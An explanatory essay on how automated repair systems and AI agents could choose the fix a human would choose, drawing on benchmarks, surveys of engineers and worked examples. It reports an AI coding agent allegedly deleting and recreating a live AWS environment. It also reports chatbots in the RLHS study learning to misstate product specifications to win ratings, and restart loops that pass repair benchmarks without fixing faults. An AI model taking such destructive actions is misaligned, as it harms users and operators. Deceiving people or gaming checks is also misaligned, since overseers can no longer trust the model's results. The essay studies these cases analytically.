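# Choosing Among Several Valid Fixes: How an Automated System Could Pick the One a Person Would Pick

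## The problem of choosing among repairs that all work

Automated repair is the use of software to fix faults in other software or in the computers that run it. A simple, older form is a watchdog program that restarts a server when it stops responding. More recently, engineers have begun giving the work to AI agents, which are language models that can read logs, run commands and change a live system. An engineer can often respond to a fault in several ways, such as restarting the server, undoing the latest change, adding capacity or rebuilding the machine from scratch, and more than one of these may work. Experienced people pick one, often quickly, for reasons beyond whether it works. It is still unclear whether anyone can specify how they choose well enough for an automated system to make the same choice.

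### The AWS outage of December 2025

The Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. The report, published two months later, cited four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire, they said that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

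Amazon rejected this account in a public reply. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. The disruption hit one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks customers' cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

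Both sides accept that Cost Explorer went down in one region in December, that an AI tool was involved (Amazon called this a coincidence) and that Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. They disagree about the cause and about a second incident, which Amazon says did not happen within AWS. Amazon calls the December interruption brief but does not say how long it lasted. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon had neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The wider argument continued into March, when Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone had removed the reference before a meeting.

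The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Access controls determine which actions an agent can take, but not which of those it takes. Even if everything in Amazon's reply is true, it leaves open why the agent, if the Financial Times is right, chose deletion over the other options. The public accounts don't identify the original fault or the alternatives, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether an experienced engineer would have acted differently. Rebuilding an environment is an ordinary fix on a test system. On a system that customers are using, most engineers would presumably look for a less disruptive fix first, but a check that tests only whether the service runs again would pass both.

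### Selection as a separate step

Repair involves four steps: detecting the fault, generating possible repairs, checking which of them work, and selecting one. The steps can overlap. A programmer can test ten candidate patches before choosing one, but an operator often learns whether a restart works only by restarting, and so has to predict whether it will work before choosing it.

Research on computer operations tends to treat generating, checking and selecting a repair as one step. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of an incident into detecting, triaging, localising, diagnosing, mitigating and learning, and all three steps fall under "mitigating". The usual measures it lists for that stage are recovery success, recovery time, side effects and whether a rollback succeeds. None of these compares the repair with what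 the engineer in charge would have done. That may be because the engineer usually still makes the repair. Of the 22 language-model systems in the paper's audit, 14 only gave advice, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could change a running system.

A mistake in checking whether a repair works can look like a mistake in choosing among repairs that work. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose new release never clears its cache. Memory fills, payments slow down, and customers' checkouts retry and add to the load. Restarting the service reduces the delays for a while, whereas rolling back the release removes the cause. An agent that only restarts the service leaves the fault in place, so it has made a checking mistake rather than an unusual choice between two valid repairs.

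Test suites for agents can accept a repair that doesn't fix the defect. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that a loop that keeps restarting components passes 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark. SREGym has 90 problems and more strictly checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy. The agents tested passed between 40.4% and 78.5% of the time. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), which has 20 tasks built around real open-source applications, the best agent passed 64.3%. Failures included wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and repairs that broke something else. So finding any valid repair is still difficult.

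Even a perfect score on either benchmark would not solve the problem of choosing among valid repairs. Clark and colleagues found that agents favour different kinds of change. Stratus, a specialised operations agent, most often edited settings in place (39–41% of its changes), while the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex leaned towards restarting whole deployments (29–40%). These figures pool successful and failed attempts across many faults, so they don't show two agents repairing the same fault in two valid ways. When that does happen, the check gives both agents the same mark.

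Before choosing a repair, an automated system also has to decide whether to act at all. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) treats this decision as the main obstacle to automation, on the grounds that proposing repairs has become easy while a wrong one can do serious damage. For instance, restarting a service that holds unfinished work can corrupt that work. The paper's formal model therefore lets the system escalate, gather more evidence or do nothing. A system that correctly decides to act still has to choose which repair to make.

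### A formal statement

Let s be a situation, consisting of the fault, the state of the system, and the circumstances that bear on the decision, such as the hour and who depends on the service. Let the valid set V(s) be all the repairs available to the system that remove the fault without breaking a stated requirement. Let h(s) be the repair in V(s) that the person responsible would choose. A selection rule c takes s and V(s) and returns one repair c(s) from V(s). The aim is for c(s) to equal h(s). The match rate is the share of cases in which they are equal.

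If V(s) contains more than one repair, all of them pass the check, so a rule that uses only the check's results cannot distinguish them. With k valid repairs, such a rule can do no better than a random guess, which matches the person's choice one time in k on average. Doing better requires further information about the repairs, the circumstances or the person.

The notation rests on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that people choose repairs that work. Sometimes they don't, in which case h(s) falls outside V(s) and there is no valid choice to match. The second is that the same person would always choose the same repair, because h(s) is a single repair. This fails when someone has no preference or when several people share the decision and disagree.

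V(s) also differs from the set of actions an agent is permitted to take. Zhao and colleagues model the permitted set as a hard limit on what an agent may do without a new human decision. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) divides the permitted set into low-risk actions, which have well-tested ways of undoing them, and high-risk ones, such as permanent configuration changes. An agent may have permission to delete an environment even when deletion isn't a valid repair, and it may lack permission to carry out a repair that is valid. Amazon's explanation of the December outage is about the permitted set.

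The closest published parallel to this formulation is *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026), which studies agents that need to repair harm they have already caused. In its example, an agent installs what looks like a routine update, and the update enrols the computer in a network of hijacked machines. The agent could cut the network connection and kill the malicious process, or roll back the update and run a virus scan. It could also restore the whole system from a backup, or wipe the disk, reinstall everything and change every password. The paper defines the best policy as the one that maximises the expected value of R(τ) subject to the final state being safe, where τ is the sequence of steps taken and R is a score for how well people would judge that recovery.

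The safety constraint serves as V(s), and R replaces the person's judgment. A score gives more information than a choice because it also shows how close the second-best option came. But Li and colleagues estimate R from the pooled judgments of many annotators, who often disagreed, so the highest-scoring option may not be the one any particular person would choose.

### A constructed example: the full disk

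The following case and its figures are invented. A company's database has filled its disk, and every attempt to write new data fails. Three repairs are available.

| Repair | Time | Cost | Destroys data? | Writes succeed again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete old logs | 2 minutes | None | Yes | Yes |
| B: enlarge the disk | 10 minutes | 200 dollars | No | Yes |
| C: rebuild from last night's backup | 180 minutes | None | Yes | Yes |

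All three repairs pass the check, "writes succeed again", which makes them plausible. To be valid, they must also break no stated requirement. Suppose the company has never written down a rule about keeping logs, losing a day's records or how long the database may be down. Then V(s) contains A, B and C. If someone had written "keep all logs for seven years", A would not be valid, so the valid set depends on what people remembered to write down as well as on the machinery.

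### Three standards of success

The weakest standard for a system facing the full disk is that it carries out a valid repair, and any of the three repairs meets it. A stricter standard is that the repair is acceptable, meaning the responsible person would let it stand even if they would have done something else. The strictest is that it is the preferred repair, the one this person would have chosen.

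Suppose the engineer on duty would delete the logs (A). She wouldn't mind a 200-dollar bill for a bigger disk (B), but she would be furious if a rebuild (C) took the database offline for three hours. All three repairs are valid, but only A and B are acceptable to her, and she prefers A. A system that chooses B or C scores zero on match rate for this case, although she would want it switched off only if it chose C. The two misses count equally toward match rate, which is a reason to report acceptability alongside it.

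The December outage is hard to place on this scale, even if the Financial Times's account is correct. Deleting Cost Explorer's environment was an invalid repair if AWS had stated that the service must stay available. Otherwise, it may have been a valid repair that no one responsible would have accepted.

### Four readings of "the option a human would pick"

So far, h(s) has been the choice one engineer would make on the spot. "The option a human would pick" could also mean other things, and each would replace h(s) with a different function.

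One option is for the system to choose the fix this person would choose now. For example, when customers are getting errors at three in the morning, the engineer deletes the logs because that takes two minutes. This choice is close to what economists call a revealed preference, and *Position* (2024), a paper on human–AI alignment, describes the corresponding goal as an agent that does "what my behaviour reveals I prefer". But behaviour includes bad habits. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates revealed preferences from instructions, intentions, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets for an AI system, and points out that people's existing choices can be mistaken. He is writing about ethics, but the point also applies to disk repairs, because a system that matched this engineer perfectly would keep deleting logs even if that were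 a bad habit.

Asking what most competent people would do removes one person's quirks. If most database engineers would enlarge the disk, because 200 dollars is little to pay to avoid an irreversible loss, then the target becomes B. But somebody has to decide who counts as competent, which is a version of Gabriel's question about which moral expert a machine should learn from. The majority may also lack local knowledge. For example, this engineer may know that the old logs are worthless.

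What the person would approve of afterwards is a separate criterion. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes in a text on Arbital between systems that take the action the user would most approve of, the action the user would tell them to take, and the action the user would prefer them to take. The next morning our engineer would approve either A or B, so approval alone doesn't decide between them. Asking which she would approve of most might settle it, but her answer could depend on when someone asks, since nobody misses the logs in the first week but an auditor wants them in March.

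Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS* how much early and late approval can differ. They trained chatbots to give shopping advice, using a language model to play the customers and rate the service. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases to the customers fell, eventually below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When the simulated customers saw how the purchase turned out before rating the service, satisfaction and real value rose together. Shopping is very different from operations, but a repair that destroys data also brings immediate relief, while the harm may take months to appear.

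The last reading is what the person would choose on reflection, with full information. Suppose the disk filled because an import job, now finished, wrote millions of duplicate customer records overnight, and almost nothing else has changed since the backup. Deleting logs or enlarging the disk would restore writes but leave someone to sort out the duplicates by hand over the following weeks. Knowing all this, the engineer might well choose C and accept three hours offline. Christiano has proposed a similar design, in which an agent picks the action that its operator would consider good "upon reflection". According to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he adds that a formal version would have to define both "the operator" and "upon reflection".

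The same fault therefore leads to repair A, B, either A or B, or C, depending on the reading. Under the reflective target, the system would even choose a repair that the engineer, knowing only what she knows at three in the morning, would stop.

The readings also require different data. Incident records mostly show what an engineer did at the time, so a system trained on them will learn to match that choice unless its builders collect something else. They would need several engineers' answers to the same case to learn the majority view, and would have to ask again once the consequences were known to measure later approval. The choice on reflection can only be estimated, since nobody has full information.

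## Valid repairs and the repair a person prefers

Most of the evidence on how people choose among working repairs comes from software development rather than operations. A bug fix is text, so researchers can store it, test it and compare it with other fixes for the same bug, which they can't easily do with an operational repair such as restarting a server.

*The Design Space of Bug Fixes and How Developers Navigate It* (Murphy-Hill, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2015) describes a bug at Microsoft that made a program display disk sizes far too large. The program had at least four layers, with the user interface at the top. The bottom layer reported sizes in kilobytes, but the user interface expected megabytes. The engineer could correct the calculation in the bottom layer or divide by a thousand in one of the layers above. Users would have seen the right number either way. He made the change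 in a higher layer because Microsoft discouraged engineers from changing the kind of interface through which the bottom layer passed on its data. He followed this guidance even though he was confident that no other program used the bottom layer's interface.

The same bug, with a few invented details, illustrates how plausible, valid, acceptable and preferred repairs differ. Suppose the only test checks one 500-megabyte disk.

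| Patch | Plausible (passes the test)? | Valid? | Acceptable? | Preferred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always display "500" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Divide by a thousand separately on each of forty screens | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Correct the bottom layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Divide by a thousand once, in a higher layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first patch is wrong for any other disk. The second works, but the engineer wouldn't accept it because whoever adds the forty-first screen will forget the division. He found the third acceptable but chose the fourth.

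### Why a test cannot rank

A correctness test only separates repairs that pass from those that fail, whereas a preference ranks them. All four patches in the table pass, so the test result can't rule out any of the 24 possible rankings.

Adding tests doesn't help identify which valid repair a person prefers. A second disk in the test suite would eliminate the patch that always displays "500", but the three remaining patches could still be ranked in six ways. A perfect suite would pass every valid repair and no others, so any stricter test would reject a repair that works.

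A team can use tests that return a number to rank valid patches, but it first needs a rule for choosing among them. It could time each patch or count the lines it changes, and correctness doesn't determine whether speed matters more than the size of the change.

Many different solutions can pass the same test. Murphy-Hill and colleagues looked at Pex4Fun, an online game in which players edit a small program until its output matches that of a hidden one. For one puzzle, the game marked 260 players' solutions correct, and no two were identical. Many of the differences were only in spacing and comments, but the players also took different approaches. Some wrote a short formula, others added up numbers in a loop or had the program call itself, and a few left in special cases for the particular inputs the game had shown them.

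A repair program that has only a test to judge patches by still has to return one patch. In practice, the order in which it tries candidates often determines which one.

### When most passing patches are wrong

Early research on automated repair judged repair programs largely by the first patch that passed the tests. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) examined two such programs, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real defects in eight open-source applications. Both programs generate thousands of small edits to suspicious lines of code, such as adding a condition to an "if" statement, and run the tests on them. Long and Rinard gave each search up to 12 hours and checked which of the passing patches were correct.

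For 45 of the 69 defects, the search space contained no correct patch. For the other 24, it usually contained one, and never more than four. Most search spaces had hundreds to a thousand wrong patches that passed every test for each correct one. The exception was the PHP interpreter, where the ratio was only in the tens. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP's test suite, which had 8,471 test cases, over ten times as many as any other application in the study.

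Searching more widely could make the results worse. On the PHP defects, Prophet's first passing patch was correct 10 times in its standard configuration and only 4 times in the largest search space. Prophet sometimes found a wrong patch that passed before it reached the correct one, and sometimes it ran out of time. SPR and Prophet did as well as they did because they ordered their searches using information from outside the tests. SPR's designers set its order by hand, while Prophet used a model trained on human patches.

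These results provide little evidence about preference, because the correct patches all matched what the developers had written and there was seldom a second correct patch to choose. The main difficulty in 2016 was telling valid patches from merely plausible ones.

Agents built on language models can read the bug report and the surrounding code, so they don't need to try thousands of edits, but they still produce plausible patches that aren't valid. AI companies have long compared coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, cite a project that added stricter tests to this set. The stricter tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the 30 best submissions.

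### How engineers choose among fixes

Murphy-Hill and colleagues wanted to know how often engineers have a real choice of fix and what determines their choice. The first author walked from office to office in four Microsoft product groups and asked 32 engineers about the last bug they had fixed. In a fifth group, he watched the bug tracker and interviewed eight more engineers, each of whom had marked a bug as fixed within the previous ten minutes. The researchers also sat in on six triage meetings, where teams decide which bugs to deal with and who will do it, and surveyed 324 Microsoft engineers and 37 developers from elsewhere.

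Interviewees' median estimate was that 52% of bugs had more than one possible fix, although individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Of the interviewees, 62% indicated that more than one fix would satisfy everyone with a stake in the bug. The researchers call these estimates rough, but if they are about right, engineers have a choice of fixes for about half of the bugs they fix, and often more than one option is acceptable.

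The fixes differed along eight dimensions. One is how far bad data travels before the program corrects it, as in the kilobyte bug. Another is how much users learn about the error. One engineer, whose program crashed when a user deleted a file, could stop the crash silently or also tell the user that something had gone wrong. Fixes also differ in accuracy. When two concurrent parts of a program interfered with each other, the engineer could synchronise them properly or make one wait a few seconds until the other had probably finished. Some of these differences can affect whether a fix is valid, since waiting a few seconds will presumably fail on a slow enough machine. An engineer whose testing tool produced malformed database queries could repair the part that generated them or replace it with a fixed list.

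The remaining dimensions are whether users have to change what they do, whether the engineer changes code that belongs to another team, how much code the fix restructures, and how much of a feature it removes. About 75% of the Microsoft respondents had removed features to get rid of a bug.

The survey also asked how often various factors influenced which fix people chose. These are the shares who answered "usually" or "always":

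| Factor | Microsoft | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't change interfaces or break compatibility | 89% | 86% |
| Keeps the integrity of the original design | 78% | 67% |
| Phase of the release cycle | 72% | 38% |
| Changes few lines of code | 55% | 65% |
| Requires little testing effort | 53% | 41% |
| Takes little time to implement | 43% | 49% |
| How often the situation occurs in practice | 41% | 27% |

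The right-hand column is rough because it comes from only 37 people. But both groups put interfaces first, which fits the engineer's decision to leave the kilobyte error where it was.

The release phase matters because a late change leaves little time to find anything it breaks. One engineer found a bug in locking code, which is meant to stop two parts of a program from using the same data at once. He doubted that the program should use that locking method at all, but he corrected the code because that was the least disruptive fix. He said he would have removed it at the start of the development cycle. The valid set V(s) might have been the same at both points, but his choice h(s) would have differed. A system given only the code and the bug could not predict which fix he wanted.

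Engineers also try to be consistent with what their team has done before. A colleague told one interviewee to fix a bug the way the team had fixed similar ones. At Microsoft, 49% of respondents said talking to the people who wrote the code usually or always helped them find the best fix. Only 24% said one person typically chose the solution, while 77% said one person implemented it.

Engineers often choose a fix other than the one they think is best. Many wanted to come back later and replace a quick fix with a proper one, but only 14% of the Microsoft respondents said this usually or always happened. A system trained to copy the fixes in a company's records would therefore reproduce many that the engineers had meant to replace.

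Those records mostly don't include the reasons for a choice. In the triage meetings, teams rarely discussed how to fix a bug. When they did, they spoke so briefly that the researchers, who lacked the team's shared background, couldn't follow the decision. In a parallel study of 200 online code reviews at Microsoft, the researchers found no substantial discussion of how to design a fix. They suspect that engineers had chosen a design before the review.

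In pilot interviews, engineers also remembered the fix they had made but had trouble recalling alternatives. Some insisted that theirs was the only possible fix, even though the researchers, who were outsiders to the project, could see others. The researchers therefore began the real interviews with a warm-up, in which engineers either saw example bugs with several fixes each or talked through how they might fix a simple bug. Most could then name alternatives for their latest bug. A few still couldn't, but agreed that a fix the interviewer suggested would have worked.

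A company's history of bug fixes therefore contains h(s) for each bug but not the rest of V(s). Anyone studying the choice, or training a system on it, has to reconstruct the options the engineer did not choose.

### What maintainers refuse

An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, or "merge". In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of maintainers' decisions with test results. It paid four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and it didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

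The maintainers approved only 68% of those human patches, so their judgment may be inconsistent, a question for the later section on disagreement. METR uses this figure as a baseline and divides each model's approval rate by it, so a model whose patches maintainers approve 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers, compared with 35 points without it. Even after allowing for noise in their decisions, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

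The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal, some about validity and others about preference. Some patches didn't resolve the reported problem or had bugs of their own, and others resolved it but broke other code. These patches were plausible but not valid, so refusing them had nothing to do with preference. A third group failed on code quality, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. These patches may well have worked, but the maintainers still didn't want them. This group isn't purely a matter of preference, because a patch that ignores a project's written standards breaks a stated requirement and so isn't valid in the sense used here.

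METR's comparison of successive models suggests that the mix of reasons for rejecting patches is changing. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, approvals barely rose, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved on Opus 4 mostly in quality. The pattern isn't uniform, though, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem than its predecessor did.

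The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch, and METR didn't compare the patches with the ones the maintainers would have written themselves. The study therefore measures acceptability, and presumably fewer patches would have matched the maintainers' own than were accepted.

METR lists several limits of its study. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write patches that maintainers would merge, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers were reviewing old problems without their usual automated checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so they are well behind the current ones.

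A newer measurement comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer lists the faults that would stop a merge ("blockers") and assigns weights to less important qualities such as readability. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The blockers determine which patches are acceptable, and the weights rank those patches, which a pass-or-fail test can't do.

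In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and kept the old printing command for the rest. Lu and colleagues call the result "behaviorally the same" as the version the maintainer wanted. It still fails a blocker, because if somebody later changes where warnings go, only the first line will move. No test of the program's present behaviour could detect this problem.

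Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the launch in June 2026, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cognition's use of its models, Claude Fable 5 later scored about 30% on the hardest tasks, against around 10% for the previous Opus model. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. The scores don't separate patches that don't work from working patches that a maintainer would refuse, so they don't measure preference alone, and they aren't comparable with METR's figures.

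Outside such experiments, a maintainer may leave a patch unmerged for reasons that have little to do with the patch. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 fixes that five coding agents submitted to real projects. Unmerged fixes often had failing tests or were incomplete, but workflow and timing problems were also common. Counting every unmerged patch as a rejected choice would therefore misclassify some of them.

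Merging doesn't prove that a patch works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looks at agents' attempts to make slow code faster. Of 30 merged fixes measured closely, 8 made the program slower at one of three workload sizes, and 14 changed the program's behavior in a way the description didn't mention. Maintainers accepted smaller fixes that removed code more often than large additions. Including a test made no detectable difference to acceptance, and most of the merged tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. The maintainers' choices sometimes fell outside V(s), so a system that copied them would also have chosen some invalid fixes.

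### Tests that reject valid fixes

Tests can also be too strict. The developers who fixed the original bug usually wrote SWE-bench Verified's tests to confirm their own fix, so a test may require a detail that isn't in the bug report.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models, o3, often failed. In 35.5% of them, the tests enforced specific details of the implementation and so rejected many fixes that worked. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description had left out. One task asks for a change that makes a diagram-drawing tool show the types of a program's variables. The original developer happened to write a helper function called "get_annotation", and the tests load it by name, so a patch that does the same job without a function of that name fails before the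 tests start.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Over-strict tests were one main cause. Human reviewers also judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, so the benchmark rejects some valid patches and accepts some invalid ones.

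OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a model had trouble with, but Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure over-strict tests across whole benchmarks. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and had them flag tasks where a reasonable, correct fix could fail. Both models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. In one flagged task, a date picker in the web framework Django crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The bug report requires only that it stop crashing, but the test requires the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returned whatever the user had typed, as the date picker already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

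To check these judgments, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the suspect tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the originals. Of these, 61% passed. That is an upper bound on the share that were valid, because looser tests also let through wrong patches. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and many of those they inspected were incomplete.

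The finding complicates METR's comparison, which assumes that maintainers would refuse every patch that fails the tests. METR checked this assumption on 27 problems, a small and non-random sample, and found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for that error rate barely changed METR's result. But if such cases are more common than the sample suggests, maintainers would have merged some patches that METR counted as refused, and the true gap between tests and maintainers is narrower than 24 points.

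An over-strict test is meant to measure validity but partly measures match rate, because a patch passes only if it repeats a choice the original developer made, even an arbitrary one. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks whose tests demand an unstated detail, such as an exact error message, yet nearly all the top submissions pass them. The agents may have followed a common convention, picked up a hint from the surrounding code, or remembered the answer. OpenAI describes a Django task whose tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1, but such recall won't help with a bug nobody has fixed yet.

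One way to avoid both errors is to stop relying on a fixed set of tests. FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt some of its tests to the names and wording in each patch. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't run the code at all. An agent reads the project as it stood before the fix and writes a weighted checklist that any correct patch should satisfy. A second model then scores each patch against the checklist.

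When one patch passed the original tests and another failed them, the resulting score ranked the passing patch higher about 83% of the time. That comparison doesn't show whether the score orders two working patches as a person would. But among patches that passed, those resembling the developer's own fix tended to score higher, even though the agent was instructed not to favour one way of solving the problem. Gerek and colleagues treat this bias as a flaw, which it is for judging correctness, but it could help predict which valid patch a developer would choose. The agent had seen only the number of lines changed in the developer's fix, so it may have shared some of the developer's sense of where a fix belongs, unless it remembered the fix from training.

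## Rules that can be written down for choosing a repair

A correctness test can't rank the repairs that pass it, so a team that cares which one its system carries out has to add a selection rule. The most direct way is to write the rule down in a form that someone without an expert's experience could apply and still choose the repair the expert would.

The main kinds of rule are a fixed order of actions, a comparison on one criterion at a time, a weighted score, lowest expected cost and least change. The constructed example of the full disk shows how they differ. The options are deleting old logs (A, 2 minutes), enlarging the disk (B, 10 minutes and 200 dollars) and rebuilding from a backup (C, 180 minutes). Only B leaves all the data intact, but the engineer on duty prefers A.

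### Fixed orders and one criterion at a time

A fixed order is a list of actions, usually starting with the least drastic. The system carries out the first one it expects to work, or tries them in turn until the fault is gone. *Autopilot* (Isard, 2007) describes Microsoft software that managed data centres with such a list, which was short. The software could leave a failing computer alone, restart it, reinstall its software or have it replaced.

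Someone has to decide what counts as drastic. If it means losing data, the rule puts enlarging the disk first and returns B. If it means time offline, the rule puts deleting logs first and returns A, which the engineer would also choose. The list also ignores amounts, so with B at the top, the system would enlarge the disk even if that cost 20,000 dollars. Trying actions in turn is risky when nobody can undo the early ones. For example, the system might permanently delete the logs and still not free enough space.

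A lexicographic rule, like alphabetical order, compares options on the most important criterion first and uses the next one only to break ties. *EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule in a program-repair agent to decide which pieces of code to suspect. Pieces that exactly match a name in the error trace come first. Ties go to pieces near the file or line named in the error, and three more criteria follow, the last of which favours shorter pieces. The agent then looks for a patch within the top three pieces. The rule ranks places to edit, not finished repairs, and EVIACT accepts the first patch that passes its tests.

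*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) includes a tool that ranks fixes. Its agents adjust a simulated power grid for which the standard power-flow calculation has stopped producing a solution. The tool tries up to 12 adjustments and lists those that solve the problem first, then those that bring a solution closer, from most to least helpful. The paper gives no order among the adjustments that solve the problem. These can still differ in quality, because the benchmark deliberately leaves voltage out of its definition of success and separately reports how much of the grid stays within the normal voltage range.

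When the main criterion is a number, strict priority lets a tiny difference decide the choice. If time comes first, a repair that is one second faster wins even if it destroys ten years of records. Treating small differences as ties avoids this, but Tversky (1969) showed in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that it can make the ranking circular. Suppose that times less than ten minutes apart count as equal, that the cheaper repair then wins, and that there are three repairs: one costs 200 dollars and takes 2 minutes, one costs 100 dollars and takes 10 minutes, and one is free and takes 18 minutes. The 10-minute repair beats the 2-minute one on price, and the 18-minute repair beats the 10-minute one on price. But the 2-minute repair beats the 18-minute one on time, so every repair loses to another and the rule can't pick one. Fixed bands such as "under 15 minutes" prevent circular rankings,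 but they put a repair that takes 14 minutes and 59 seconds in a different band from one that takes two seconds longer.

### A weighted score

A weighted score converts every criterion into a common unit and adds up the results. For the full disk, let the lowest score win, where

score = minutes + 0.05 × dollars + w (if the repair destroys data).

A dollar then counts as much as three seconds, and w is the delay, in minutes, that the company would accept to avoid destroying data.

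| Repair | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: delete old logs | 2 + 0 + w | 2 + w |
| B: enlarge the disk | 10 + 0.05 × 200 | 20 |
| C: rebuild from last night's backup | 180 + 0 + w | 180 + w |

A beats B when w is below 18, because 2 + w is then less than 20. C never wins, because it takes longer than A and is no better on anything else in the formula. Unlike a lexicographic rule, the score lets a big enough advantage on one criterion outweigh a disadvantage on another. If the bigger disk cost only 40 dollars, B would score 12, and w would have to be below 10 for A to win.

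The engineer's choice of A fits any w from 0 up to 18. Researchers can narrow such a range by fitting a formula to many of an expert's past judgements.

Now suppose an audit is under way and the auditors have asked for the old logs. The engineer would no longer delete them to save eight minutes and 200 dollars. The formula matches her choice only if w is above 18. No single value of w fits both situations, so the team adds a rule that w is 500 during an audit. A now scores 502, so the system enlarges the disk.

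The new rule soon needs exceptions. The auditors may care only about payment records, while the logs on this disk come from a web server. Someone may already have copied the logs to an archive. Or the cloud provider may have no larger disks available, which leaves A and C. Both destroy data, so w adds the same amount to both scores, and the system deletes the logs however large w is. The formula has only one term for data loss, so it counts losing logs that auditors need the same as losing a day of customer records. The team could instead write "keep all logs during an audit" into its requirements. That would remove A from the valid set and leave only C, which takes the database offline for three hours.

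Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, finds a similar weakness in fixed weights between ethical goals. A weight that sensibly balances the total wellbeing of today's population against its average might make the average irrelevant if the population became much larger. Weights for repairs can also fail when the scale changes. A penalty of half a minute per gigabyte of deleted data adds 5 minutes for 10 gigabytes of logs, and A still beats B. For 10,000 gigabytes it adds more than three days, so the system would accept a repair that was much worse in other ways to keep the logs, even if they were worthless.

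Some current systems nevertheless fix such weights in advance. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, present a tool that finds where an AI system falls short of the EU's AI Act and recommends corrective actions from a catalogue. It scores each action as

0.55 × text match + 0.25 × system fit − 0.20 × effort.

Text match measures the keyword overlap between the action and the problem. System fit is 1.0 for an action meant for exactly this type of AI system and 0.2 for one meant for a different type. Effort is 0.3 for an action that takes a lot of work, 0.1 for one that takes a moderate amount and 0 for an easy one.

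These weights reflect a judgement about what matters. Replacing the most laborious action with the easiest improves the score by only 0.06, the same as a rise of about 0.11 in text match. An organisation short of engineers might well want effort to count for more. Driouich and colleagues call the weights "calibrated" but don't explain how they set them.

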